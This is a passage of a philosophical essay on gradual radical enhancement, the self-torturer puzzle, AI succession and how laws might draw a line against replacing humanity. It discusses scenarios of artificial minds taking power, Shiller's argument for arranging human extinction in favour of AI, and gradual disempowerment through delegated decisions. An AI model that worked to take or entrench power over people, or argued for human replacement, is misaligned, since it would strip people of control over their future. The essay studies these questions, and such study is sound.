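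Agar also thinks radical enhancement might cut us off from our own pasts. John Danaher, who writes about the ethics of technology, summarises this argument in a post for the institute IEET. The brain keeps only an outline of a memory and fills in the rest each time, using what the person now knows and cares about. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot in his final years that he had been president. Agar guesses that Reagan still had some of the outlines but had lost the background knowledge he needed to rebuild those memories. A radically enhanced person would have plenty of knowledge but might not care enough to remember. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote the post, and he expects the ride would seem trivial to an enhanced version of himself.

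Relationships might suffer too. Davies describes two of Agar's scenarios. In one, only one partner in a couple undergoes radical cognitive enhancement and comes to enjoy the other's company roughly as adults enjoy the company of children. In the other, both partners undergo it, and their new interests diverge.

Agar relies on values that he thinks humans share as a species. Blackford doubts there are many such values, and suggests that wanting to get past our limits might be one of them. Davies thinks the argument works just as well if it appeals to an individual's values. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will become a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is not inhuman, but she has reason to resist the change.

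On Davies's version, how much Ana stands to lose depends on what she values most. She should be wary of the later upgrades if she cares most about her sister and her friends, but she may have little to fear if she has always wanted above all to understand the universe.

### The exchange about gradual change

Agar seemed to have in mind an abrupt change, such as uploading a whole mind to a computer. In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), Danaher asked why the change couldn't be gradual, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. We would end up very different, but so does an infant who grows up.

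In his reply, Agar agreed that abrupt changes are more frightening, but said that we can also have reason to resist gradual ones. Sudden dementia would be terrifying, but if dementia is undesirable, we should also try to prevent it when it comes on slowly.

The comparison does show that reaching a bad outcome slowly doesn't make it good. But nearly everyone agrees that dementia is bad, because it takes away the abilities a person needs to pursue almost anything she values. Ana's upgrades give her more of those abilities. So the comparison can't show that enhancement is bad, and Agar needs his separate argument about values to do that.

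Another difference is that someone with advanced dementia can't follow an Austen novel, whereas Ana in year 60 can follow it better than ever but may no longer want to. People often lose interest in things without regretting it, as most adults have with hide-and-seek. Losing interest in her sister would be more serious. So we need to know which interests the upgrades would weaken, and neither Agar nor anyone else has much evidence about that.

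Davies's young radical is a better comparison for gradual enhancement than dementia. She will keep all her faculties and, at fifty, be perfectly content with her views. She still has a reason to resist the change now, and that reason is no weaker if she changes slowly, as people who come to resemble their parents usually do.

Danaher, though, was replying to the argument that radical enhancement might destroy a person's identity, not claiming that a bad outcome becomes good if it comes slowly. Slowness matters much more to whether a person survives than to whether the outcome is good. If survival requires only a chain of strong links, a slow series of changes can preserve Ana where a sudden change might not. Agar's letter is mostly about what makes a future worth having. They could both be right, in which case Ana would survive the century but lose much of what she had lived for.

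Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argue that nearly all of us are glad we grew up, although we lost some childish pleasures, so we might be just as glad to grow up again by becoming posthuman. Agar answers that children's choices are provisional in a way that adults' choices are not. Parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army, because the children will be better informed as adults and might object. If we planned to become posthuman, we would have to treat our own marriages and careers as provisional too, without posthuman parents to advise us. Posthumans who planned further enhancements would be in the same position, so perhaps nobody would ever reach adulthood.

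Danaher thinks Agar has come close to defining adulthood as the stage after which nobody should want to change. He also points out that the people who go first can guide the rest. This reply suits Ana's city especially well, because anyone nervous about their next upgrade can talk to a neighbour who had it last year, although the neighbour can only tell them about that next upgrade.

### Quinn's self-torturer

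Suppose the upgrades do take away something Ana cares about. Refusing any upgrade whose harms outweigh its benefits may not protect her. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a case in which this policy seems to lead to disaster.

A man wears a device that he can never remove, which passes an electric current through his body. It has a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one, and he gets $10,000 each time he does. He can never turn it down. The settings are so close together that he can't feel any difference between one and the next, but the high settings are agonising. His reasoning goes like this:

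1. At setting 1 he would feel the same as at setting 0 and have $10,000 more, so he prefers setting 1.
2. The same is true of setting 2 compared with setting 1, and of every later setting compared with the one before.
3. So each week he should turn the dial.
4. But at setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all his winnings, which White (2017) puts at $10 million, to return to setting 0.

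His preferences are intransitive, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. Yet each preference seems reasonable. Most people would accept $10,000 for no noticeable pain but would not accept lifelong torture for any sum.

One response is that at least one of his choices must be a mistake. If we can measure pain and money on the same scale, and the pain at the end outweighs all the money, then some turn of the dial must have added more pain than the money for that turn was worth. To see how this might work for Ana, suppose every upgrade is worth 10 points to her. The first also takes away 0.2 points of closeness to the people she loves, the second takes away 0.4, the third 0.6, and so on.

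| Upgrades | Total gain | Total loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 11 | +89 |
| 25 | 250 | 65 | +185 |
| 50 | 500 | 255 | +245 |
| 75 | 750 | 570 | +180 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,010 | −10 |

The fifty-first upgrade is the first that does Ana more harm than good, though by only a fifth of a point. She should stop at about year 50, but she won't notice anything special about that year, and if she carries on to year 100 she will be slightly worse off than when she began.

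Elson defends a solution of this kind in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. He thinks the puzzle is a sorites argument about what to do, and that its tolerance premise, "the next turn is always worth it", is false like other tolerance premises, although where it fails may be vague or unknowable.

Elson draws a comparison with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, before nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a pile that isn't one, so he always has a reason to start a little later, and he ends up with nothing. If a cairn needed exactly fifteen stones, each stone took half an hour and he had ten hours of daylight, he could relax for two and a half hours and then begin. But "cairn" is vague, so he has no exact deadline for starting.

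Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think the mistake is to judge every choice on its own. Many of our aims are vague projects, which we don't complete at any definite moment. If you are writing a book, one more minute with the newspaper will never stop you finishing it, but you won't finish if you reason like that every minute. A rational person has to do enough for the book over the whole period, so she may work on it at a given moment even if, considering that moment alone, she would rather read the newspaper.

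The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. He may stop at any point that lets him do acceptably well at both. Tenenbaum and Raffman set the payment at $100,000 per turn, and someone who gets the offer only once should take it, because a single turn doesn't threaten a relatively pain-free life. They prefer this account to one that tells him to pick a setting in advance and stick to it, since a man who planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26 would hardly have been irrational.

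The two solutions differ on whether each choice should do as much good as possible, but both imply that Ana should stop somewhere in the middle and not wait for an upgrade that is obviously one too many.

### From one person to a city

Environmental damage often involves a conflict of interests. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun, which makes no meaningful difference to the climate. When millions of people do this, each gets the pleasure of one drive, but everyone suffers the combined effect on the climate.

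But Andreou (2005), in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argues that a group can do terrible damage even if its members have no conflicting interests. Such a group can behave like the self-torturer, repeatedly accepting a negligible harm for a small benefit until the harms add up to something it never wanted. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives flights and air conditioning as everyday examples.

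If Andreou is right, even a wise council that cared about everyone in Ana's city might approve every upgrade and then regret the result. Competition would make this more likely. If Ana's colleagues have all taken the year 30 upgrade, she may lose her job by refusing it, even if they would all have preferred to stop at year 29.

None of this shows that enhancement works like the dial. For that, the upgrades would have to cause losses that accumulate. Each loss would have to seem smaller than the benefit that came with it, while the total loss would have to outweigh all the benefits together. Upgrades would also have to be hard to reverse, since a self-torturer who could turn the dial down would do so. The comparison fails if upgrades only add abilities, or if the losses level off after a few years.

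The comparison also fails in one respect even if all those conditions hold. The self-torturer wants the same things throughout and ends up desperate to go back, whereas Ana's wants change along the way, and she may be delighted in year 100.

Suppose we alter the device to match, so that it causes no pain but each turn makes the man care very slightly less about his children. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million, is indifferent to his children and wouldn't pay a dollar to return to setting 0. I think most parents would refuse to start if they expected to reach the end, and hearing how contented he was wouldn't reassure them. So a series of choices can end badly by the standards of the person who began it, even if nobody at the end regrets it.

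### When the people who approve have changed

In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) gives the most detailed defence of the slow route. He accepts much of Agar's case but thinks it applies only when unenhanced adults become radically enhanced. A society could instead make moderate enhancements, wait until they were normal, and then make more. After enough generations its members would be radically enhanced by our standards, though nobody would have gone through a radical change.

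Brennan would limit enhancements to moderate changes from what the person was like at about the age of two. People would receive some of them before birth or in infancy, when they have little identity to lose. This limit would rule out most of Ana's series, since she starts at thirty and ends far beyond the human range. Brennan's proposal is much closer to the birth route. Brennan admits that it will disappoint many transhumanists, because they will die long before anyone becomes posthuman.

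He thinks this approach has the advantage that every generation gets a say. The public would debate each round of enhancement, scientists would study the effects, and people could call off the project if it was making humanity worse.

Suppose Ana's city votes every twenty-five years, and each vote passes with 80 per cent support. It doesn't follow that 80 per cent of the founders, or even one of them, would have supported the whole change. The voters in year 75 compared their own lives with slightly more enhanced ones. The founders might have compared life in year 0 with life in year 100, but the city never voted on that choice.

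We also can't combine the votes as if one group had cast them all. Blackford points out that radical enhancement will change the standards by which people later judge whether it was a good idea. If an early upgrade makes people slightly less attached to their families, the next generation of voters will be slightly less worried about an upgrade that does the same again. So the option to stop protects something only while enough voters still care about it.

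The founders could also approve the whole series by deciding to trust whatever their descendants choose. Parents do something like this when they bring up children to make up their own minds. But most of these parents assume limits. They expect their children to disagree with them about religion or politics, but not to stop caring about other people. If the founders' trust rests on a similar assumption, it doesn't cover a future in which that assumption proves false.

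This doesn't mean the founders should have a permanent veto. Danaher doubts that any one stage of a life automatically has authority over the others, and it is even harder to see why the dead should control the living. The voters of year 75 can reasonably decide how to live in year 76, but their decision isn't evidence that the founders would have accepted the result.

Brennan concedes that humanity would lose something even if the project went well. He thinks that if we had evolved from *Homo erectus* only a few hundred years ago, we would find our ancestors more interesting than we do now, but the cultural and philosophical history that interested us would still be our own species'. Enhanced people might similarly lose touch with everything we have done. He replies that we could regard this loss as part of growth, since humanity would have chosen it to improve itself. That may satisfy people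 who share the ambition, but the choice would be made by a long succession of different people, and those who vote first would mind the loss most.

### The reversal test and the case for keeping things

The founders may just be attached to what they are used to. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to check for this, called the reversal test. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, we ask her whether lowering it would be bad too. If she thinks so, she should explain why the present level is best, or at least why changing it would be a mistake. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are.

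Most people who oppose raising everyone's intelligence would also be horrified by a proposal to lower it. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the level that is best for us.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a stronger version. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain, and doctors prevent any loss of intelligence with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than before if nobody intervenes. Putting the chemical back to prevent this would seem perverse. If we should let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why we should object to raising it on purpose.

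The test is good at exposing bias against a single upgrade. It is less useful for judging the whole century of upgrades, because people can apply it again after every step. The residents of year 60 would not want to lose their abilities, so they would have to explain why they shouldn't gain a few more, and they may have no better explanation than the founders had.

The same attitude makes Brennan's option to stop less helpful than it sounds. In year 60 the city could decide to stop, but it would find it very hard to go back to year 40. That would mean making children less capable than their parents, which most people would regard as injuring the children.

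The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered an explanation that doesn't require the present level to be the best. As Davies describes it, Cohen thought we should be somewhat biased towards valuable things that already exist. We would have a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue to make a better one, even though doing so would add to the beauty in the world. We should care about valuable things for themselves and their histories, not just for how much value they provide. Davies thinks this is clearest with friends, since anyone who would drop a friend for somebody slightly kinder and funnier hasn't understood friendship.

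If Cohen is right, the founders can pass the reversal test. They can object to changes in either direction because either would destroy something they cherish, without having to claim that nothing could be better. But a large enough improvement can outweigh the bias Cohen defends, and he doesn't say how large.

Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu replied in 2013 that Cohen's view is not a general objection to enhancement. According to Davies, they accept that Cohen's view may give us a reason to preserve our nature, but argue that some enhancements respect what is already valuable and that others may be needed to preserve it. A drug that protected Ana's memory as she aged would help her keep her friendships and her character, so Cohen would have no reason to object to it and might well recommend it.

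This reply works for upgrades that protect or add to what Ana has, but less well for the series as a whole, which replaces almost everything. If we destroyed a statue chip by chip over a century while adding equally fine new marble, we would still lose the old statue. Someone who shares Cohen's bias could welcome most of the early upgrades and refuse the rest.

### Two histories with the same ending

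We can test how much the path matters by making the endings identical. Suppose that by year 100 Ana and her neighbours have replaced their brains with artificial ones. In the second city, residents built artificial minds in the first year and put them in charge, and the last human resident has died. The two populations have the same abilities, values and feelings, and differ only in their memories of how they got there. Is there still a reason to prefer Ana's city?

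The most obvious difference is that people in the second city may have died by violence, while nobody in Ana's did. This would be decisive if the machines or their builders had killed the residents. But suppose the residents lived long, comfortable lives and had no children. They all died, though nobody killed them, whereas Ana and her neighbours may have survived the whole century. On the birth route, the founders die in both cities, so this difference in survival disappears.

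Consent has similar limits. Ana agreed to every upgrade, while the second city's residents may have had no say before machines began running their government. That would be a serious wrong. But if they had all voted for the machines after a long and honest debate, they would have consented to more than Ana's founders did, because they would have voted on the outcome itself.

The slow route's opportunities to stop are harder to match. The second city made one irreversible decision, based on guesses about minds that didn't exist yet. People in Ana's city could see the effects of each upgrade before choosing the next. Even if their standards were drifting, they had a good chance of noticing an upgrade that made people cruel or unable to enjoy anything. If we don't know how either history will turn out, this is a strong reason to prefer the slow one, but it gives us no reason to prefer its ending,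 since both end the same way.

Agar says there is nothing wrong with preferring to have human children, and mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents can't relate to children whose minds are far beyond theirs. On the slow route, no parent has to face this, because each generation brings up children only slightly more capable than itself. It passes on its homes and quarrels to them and sees these continue. The artificial minds might know the founders' history equally well, but nobody in the second city brought them up. Most people value that kind of relationship, which gives them a reason to prefer Ana's city even if an outsider could see no difference between the two cities at the end.

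Bernard Williams defended this sort of partiality in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He argued that favouring human beings reflects our point of view, which is the only one we have. He denied that it is like racism or that it depends on humans being important to the universe. He imagined fair-minded aliens, wiser than we are, whose plans for the world have little room for us. If someone argued that we should impartially support those plans, Williams thought we should ask which side that person was on.

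This gives the residents of the second city a good reason to refuse to hand over power, even to better minds. Its implications for Ana's city are less clear, because the residents there never divide into two sides. Every year, the slightly more enhanced people are their own children and neighbours. A founder who is loyal to her descendants can wish them well whatever they become, but if she is loyal only to beings like herself, none remain in either city by year 100.

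The philosopher Derek Shiller rejects the preference for the slow route. In "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), he argues that if we can give future generations a much better world by making a comparatively small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do so. We may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including ones that would give them better lives than ours. If so, he concludes, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

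On this argument the slow route is worse, because for a century people would live less good lives than the machines could have had. Cohen would reply that creating more value isn't always a sufficient reason to destroy what we have, and Williams would ask whose side Shiller was on. A practical objection is that Shiller's conclusion depends on the artificial creatures being conscious and happy, and the dispute over silicon brains shows how uncertain that is. If they felt nothing, the second city would have given up its people without creating any happy lives, and nobody would be left to find out.

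The economist Robin Hanson argues in essays such as "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" (2023) that much of what people fear about AI is really fear of the future. Even without AI, he says, our descendants would keep changing until their values and ways of life seemed alien to us, and they would eventually take over from us. A farmer from two thousand years ago might be appalled by how most of us live, but we don't usually think he should have been able to prevent it.

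Hanson's argument is strong against anyone who opposes AI succession only because the successors would be strange, since Ana's great-grandchildren will be strange too. But it doesn't address the objections about killing, consent and irreversible mistakes, which concern how people treat one another along the way. One could also accept his comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, that we should try harder to influence ordinary change as well.

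People who oppose AI succession but welcome enhancement therefore face an awkward choice. If they object to how succession happens, they may have to accept a gentle replacement that everybody voted for. An objection to a world without anyone like us also applies to year 100 in Ana's city.

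## Whether a ban on AI succession could name a line

The law against AI succession in Ana's city is imaginary, and no real statute, treaty draft or published proposal appears to ban AI succession by name. Lawmakers and campaigners have instead written about related issues, such as building superintelligence, giving legal rights to AI systems, and altering the genes that children inherit. Their wording gives some idea of what a ban could look like. We can check how each text would apply to Ana's city and to the second city, which puts artificial minds in charge in its first year.

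### The nearest real texts

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 70,000 people. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the early supporters. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. An introductory note describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

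The second city would probably break this ban in its first year. Ana would not, because the signatories are worried about AI, but her upgrades would change what the ban covers. If she and her neighbours are still human, "all humans" includes them, and a machine that would have outperformed everybody in year 0 may outperform nobody in year 100. The same wording would then allow Ana's city to build the kind of machine that the second city built illegally.

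Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows which training run would produce such an AI, so they set their limits much lower. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and requires monitoring above 10^22, though they admit that these numbers are guesses.

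Ana could take drugs for a century without coming near either limit, but an implant might reach them. Suppose hers has the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip, and learns continuously at full speed. If that counts as a training run, she would need monitoring after about 117 days and would break the treaty after 32 years. The draft also forbids more than sixteen H100s' worth of chips in one place outside a monitored facility, so seventeen residents with the same implant could not legally meet for dinner at home. Scher and colleagues wrote these limits for data centres, and applying them to chips in people's heads can produce strange results.

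Other treaty proposals also target machines. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) suggested a worldwide limit on the computing power used for any AI system. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

Several American states have instead denied AI the status of a legal person. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", without defining "artificial intelligence". North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* removes AI from the general definition of "person". This is weaker than Idaho's rule because legislators dropped an earlier wording that would have prohibited granting personhood at all (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*,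 2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, in FastDemocracy's summary, excludes AI and "any type of machine". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with laws or bills of this kind.

None of these laws stops anyone from building artificial minds or obeying them. A legal person is roughly anything that can hold legal rights or duties, and Liebman points out that corporations and ships already qualify. The second city's machines could run everything without being legal persons, as long as the residents followed their recommendations.

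Utah's version could affect Ana's city more than the second one. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* and forbids courts and legislators from recognising legal personhood in AI, nonhuman animals, or any other living thing that is not a human being. If children on the birth route (where each generation starts life slightly more enhanced than the last) eventually belonged to a new species, no court could recognise their rights. The law would deny these children legal personhood without preventing anyone from creating them, though they would presumably repeal it if they came to fill the legislature.

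The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has the most detailed definition of AI, covering any "software, machine, or system" that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produces its outputs by computation. The bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as a manager or officer of any legal entity, which comes closer than anything else here to forbidding a handover of power. It was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

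Suppose Dave lives in Ohio and surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain with silicon each month. His first chip may well be an AI system under the bill, but Dave is still a natural person. By month 100 his whole brain arguably fits the bill's definition of an AI system, but the bill gives no percentage at which he would stop being a natural person and become one. If a court decided that he had become an AI system, his marriage might be void, and his house would go to whoever was responsible for "development, deployment, or operation", which could be the clinic. The bill also declares all AI systems nonsentient, so the court would not need to consider the arguments of Chalmers or his critics about whether Dave was still conscious.

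Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, allows people to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. In 2002 the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a worldwide treaty against what they called species-altering procedures. It would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy by cloning or with an embryo that has deliberately modified inheritable genes.

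| Text | Ana, with drugs | Ana, with implants | Children with edited genes | Second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Never applies | Probably never | Never | Forbids it in year 1 |
| Scher and colleagues | Never | When an implant passes a computing limit | Never | Forbids it before the machines exist |
| Idaho Code | Never | Unclear, as AI is undefined | Only if they are not human | Denies the machines personhood |
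| Utah Code | Never | Unclear, as AI is undefined | If they become a new species | Denies the machines personhood |
| North Dakota Legislative Assembly | Never | Unclear, as AI is undefined | Only if they are not human | Leaves machines out of "person" |
| Ohio General Assembly | Never | At some unstated share of silicon | Never | Bars the machines from office and property |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | Only if a drug alters her genes | Never | At the first edit | Never |
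| Annas, Andrews and Isasi | Never | Never | At the first pregnancy | Never |

The two genetic texts would stop the birth route at the first edited embryo, even if the edit was trivial, but parents could keep selecting among unedited embryos for centuries. When any of the eight texts applies to Ana or her descendants, the step that triggers it usually has little to do with how much anyone has changed.

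### How courts live with vague words

A ban that named AI succession would have to use vague words like "humanity" and "replace". But most laws contain vague words, and courts have long dealt with them.

In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the answer from the word alone and has to choose, usually by considering the rule's purpose.

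The second city is in the core of a ban on replacing humanity with artificial minds. Ana's city in year 1 is clearly outside it. If its residents have silicon brains by year 100, the city is in the penumbra, and a judge would want to know what the founders were trying to prevent. Nothing in Ana's city would concern founders who feared that machines would kill people, but the city probably would concern founders who wanted beings like themselves to stay in charge. So the founders could help the judge a great deal by stating their purpose, even if they could not define "humanity".

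A law's purpose does not settle every case. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott considers a British law against open-air raves whose music is likely to seriously distress people living nearby. He imagines a million organisers on trial, each of whom played the music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The first is clearly guilty and the last clearly innocent. A court that hears them in order must at some point convict one organiser and acquit the next, although no neighbour could have told the two raves apart. Endicott accepts that such cases may have no legally right answer, even though the court must still decide them. He doesn't think the lack of a right answer makes the law a failure.

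But somebody planning an upgrade needs to know the answer in advance. American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it prohibits. *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, calls Utah's personhood law "vague and unconstitutional on its face". The case was still pending in June 2026. A clinic that risked prosecution for upgrade 60 would have a stronger claim.

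Legislators can avoid the problem by stipulating a line. In most countries, people legally become adults at eighteen, although they mature gradually and some sixteen-year-olds have better judgement than some thirty-year-olds. A country needs some rule, because it would be bad to let either toddlers or nobody sign contracts. It could test each person's maturity, but such tests are expensive and officials can abuse them, as officials in the American South did when they used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. An age limit costs little to check, and everyone knows it in advance. Seventeen or nineteen might have worked about as well as eighteen, but the law would still need a line.

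The 14-day rule for embryo research has a firmer basis. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. Around then a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo rarely splits into twins. People who disagreed about the moral status of embryos could accept the limit because it was easy to check and matched a real change in the embryo. Parliament made it law in 1990.

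A stipulated line can still move, though. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing human embryos beyond fourteen days off its list of forbidden experiments and left it to case-by-case review, perhaps for good reasons. But if legislators may always extend a limit slightly because a slight extension does no harm, a series of amendments could extend it indefinitely, by the same reasoning as the sorites argument.

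### Six places to put the line

The simplest thing to measure might be living brain tissue. Suppose the law required at least half of the working parts of a person's brain to be alive. This would rule out uploads and the second city's machines, and it would stop Dave in month 51. It would not cover Ana at all if her upgrades were drugs and training. It would be hard on Dave, whose psychology the surgery leaves unchanged, and on stroke patients who might one day need large artificial replacements. If Ana kept her whole brain and added an implant with three times as many working parts, she would also fail the test, because only a quarter of the total would be alive, even though she had lost nothing.

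Descent is even easier to check, since a birth certificate is usually enough. A rule that only the descendants of human parents may inherit the city excludes all the machines in the second city. It excludes no one in Ana's city on any route, even if her descendants lose the ability to reason. The rule would wrongly exclude very few people. One might be a child whom scientists grew from a wholly synthetic genome, who would have no parents in the ordinary sense but could otherwise be like any other baby.

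Someone who worries about what future rulers can do, rather than what they are made of, will prefer a limit on capability. If the law sets that limit by the founders' range of ability, it treats the two cities alike, though the second city crosses the limit at once and Ana crosses it later. But a billion machines of average human ability could still overwhelm a million residents without any machine crossing the limit. The limit would also apply to a girl whose natural ability is slightly above the founders' range. The law could exempt natural ability, but then it would punish her classmate for using a chip to do the same sums.

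The state laws on personhood mostly rely on origin. An AI is an artefact, something people made, and a person isn't. This test covers the second city without measuring ability. Ana's case is harder because each of her chips is an artefact and she is not. The law would have to settle how many artificial parts make a person an artefact. A narrow reading would leave out children whose genes an engineer designed, since they are born in the usual way. Extending the term to anyone whose traits somebody chose might include them, but it would also include healthy children whose parents selected an embryo to avoid a disease.

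A limit on the pace of change would give people time to notice mistakes. It would forbid the second city's sudden handover, and perhaps overnight uploading. It would allow Ana's century of upgrades, and also a slower version of the second city that introduced one machine official a month. But it would wrongly forbid good changes that happen fast. An overnight cure for advanced dementia might change a patient's mind more than any of Ana's upgrades changes hers, and nobody would want doctors to spread it over twenty years.

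The last candidate is decisive power. A city might allow artificial minds to exist, work and even vote, but forbid any arrangement in which people could no longer overrule or replace them. This line addresses succession more directly than the others. It covers the second city even if its machines are kind and have no legal status. It doesn't cover a city whose people stay in control until the last of them dies childless and only machines remain, or Ana's city if the residents still count as people. Read strictly, it would also forbid some useful safety systems, such as a reactor shutdown designed so that a panicking operator can't cancel it.

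Legislators could combine lines, for example by banning anything without human ancestors from holding power that people cannot take back. That ban would apply to the second city but not to Ana, which may be all that many opponents of AI succession want. But anyone who also objects to the minds in Ana's city in year 100 needs a rule that applies to her, and that rule has to compare her with something earlier.

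### Last year or the beginning

A stepwise test compares each change with the state just before it, while a baseline test compares each state with one fixed starting point. Each of Ana's upgrades removes 5 per cent of her remaining links. The table shows the first upgrade that each version of a law would forbid.

| Rule | First forbidden upgrade |
|---|---|
| No upgrade may remove more than 4% of present links | 1 |
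| No upgrade may remove more than 5% of present links | None |
| She must keep 90% of her original links | 3 |
| She must keep 50% of her original links | 14 |
| She must keep 25% of her original links | 28 |
| She must keep 10% of her original links | 45 |
| She must keep 1% of her original links | 90 |

Because Ana's upgrades are all the same size, a limit on each step forbids either the first upgrade or none of them. The clinic could easily get around even the 4 per cent limit by splitting each upgrade into two smaller ones, six months apart, each removing about 2.5 per cent. Legislators could respond by limiting the loss over a whole year. With a limit of 1 per cent a year, Ana would still fall below half of her original links, but it would take 69 years instead of fourteen.

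A baseline limit stops Ana at a definite upgrade, whatever the size of the steps. Setting it at half is arbitrary, as is setting adulthood at eighteen. Someone could argue for 40 or 60 per cent, and no fact about Ana makes the fourteenth upgrade the one that ends her. But if the founders want to prevent the outcome in year 100, they need a limit somewhere before it, and a baseline limit works. It would also have protected the self-torturer, who went wrong by comparing each setting with the one before.

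A line based on psychological links would be hard to apply because nobody can count them. The law would have to use a substitute, much as it uses age in place of maturity. It might allow thirteen upgrades per person, but clinics would then make each upgrade bigger. An official could give Ana a long questionnaire about her memories, plans and values when she starts, and repeat it every year, but people can learn to give the right answers, and a better memory would make that easier.

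People can also fail the test without any upgrades. If ordinary life breaks 2 per cent of a person's links a year, someone who starts at thirty falls below half at sixty-five. The real rate is unknown. A sensible law would not punish people for ageing, so it might count only the links that upgrades break. Someone would then have to decide whether Ana lost interest in music because of a chip or because she was getting older. If the law instead counted every loss but forbade only further upgrades, it would refuse a memory drug to a woman of seventy because she had changed her religion, moved abroad and forgotten her youth. It might also refuse treatment to people with dementia, who have lost the most links, unless the treatment restored those links.

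A child born in year 60 has no links to year 0. If the law measures her against herself at birth, she may change as much as Ana did, but from a much higher starting point, and so may her children. So the baseline for births has to be a population. If average IQ rises by 7.5 points a generation, as in the birth-route example, and the law forbids parents to raise it more than 30 points above the founders' average, the fourth generation reaches the limit and the fifth exceeds it.

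But average scores have changed before without any enhancement. In many countries, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), probably because of changes such as more schooling and better health. A limit set in 1900 at 30 points above the average might have come close to ruling out the average child of 2000. Most of us would say the limit was wrong, not the schooling. So a ban based on a population baseline also needs a way to distinguish the changes it is meant to stop from other changes, and a body with the authority to do that for generations.

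### When nobody breaks the law

All these lines forbid something that a person or a city does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any event that looks like a takeover.

They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or going on strike, but also just by being necessary, since a government that starves its workforce soon has no revenue.

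If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, that second kind of influence disappears. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. We also can't rely on one institution to correct another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it more just as it needs them less. Elections and parliaments may continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

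A third imaginary city bans both upgrades and artificial rulers. Each year its residents hand over to AI systems 5 per cent of the decisions they still make themselves. After fourteen years they make fewer than half of the decisions they used to, and after a hundred years they make 0.6 per cent, the same share that Ana keeps of her links. The residents' descent, brain tissue and mental abilities have not changed. Ohio's bill would forbid them to appoint an AI as manager, but would let them appoint a human who signs whatever the AI suggests. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would stop AI systems from becoming much more powerful, but it deliberately preserves access to existing ones, so people could keep delegating decisions to those.

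Only the line about decisive power applies here, and it needs a baseline too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of big corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. A law could set limits on such figures. But they list where the critical thresholds lie as an open research question, and they expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

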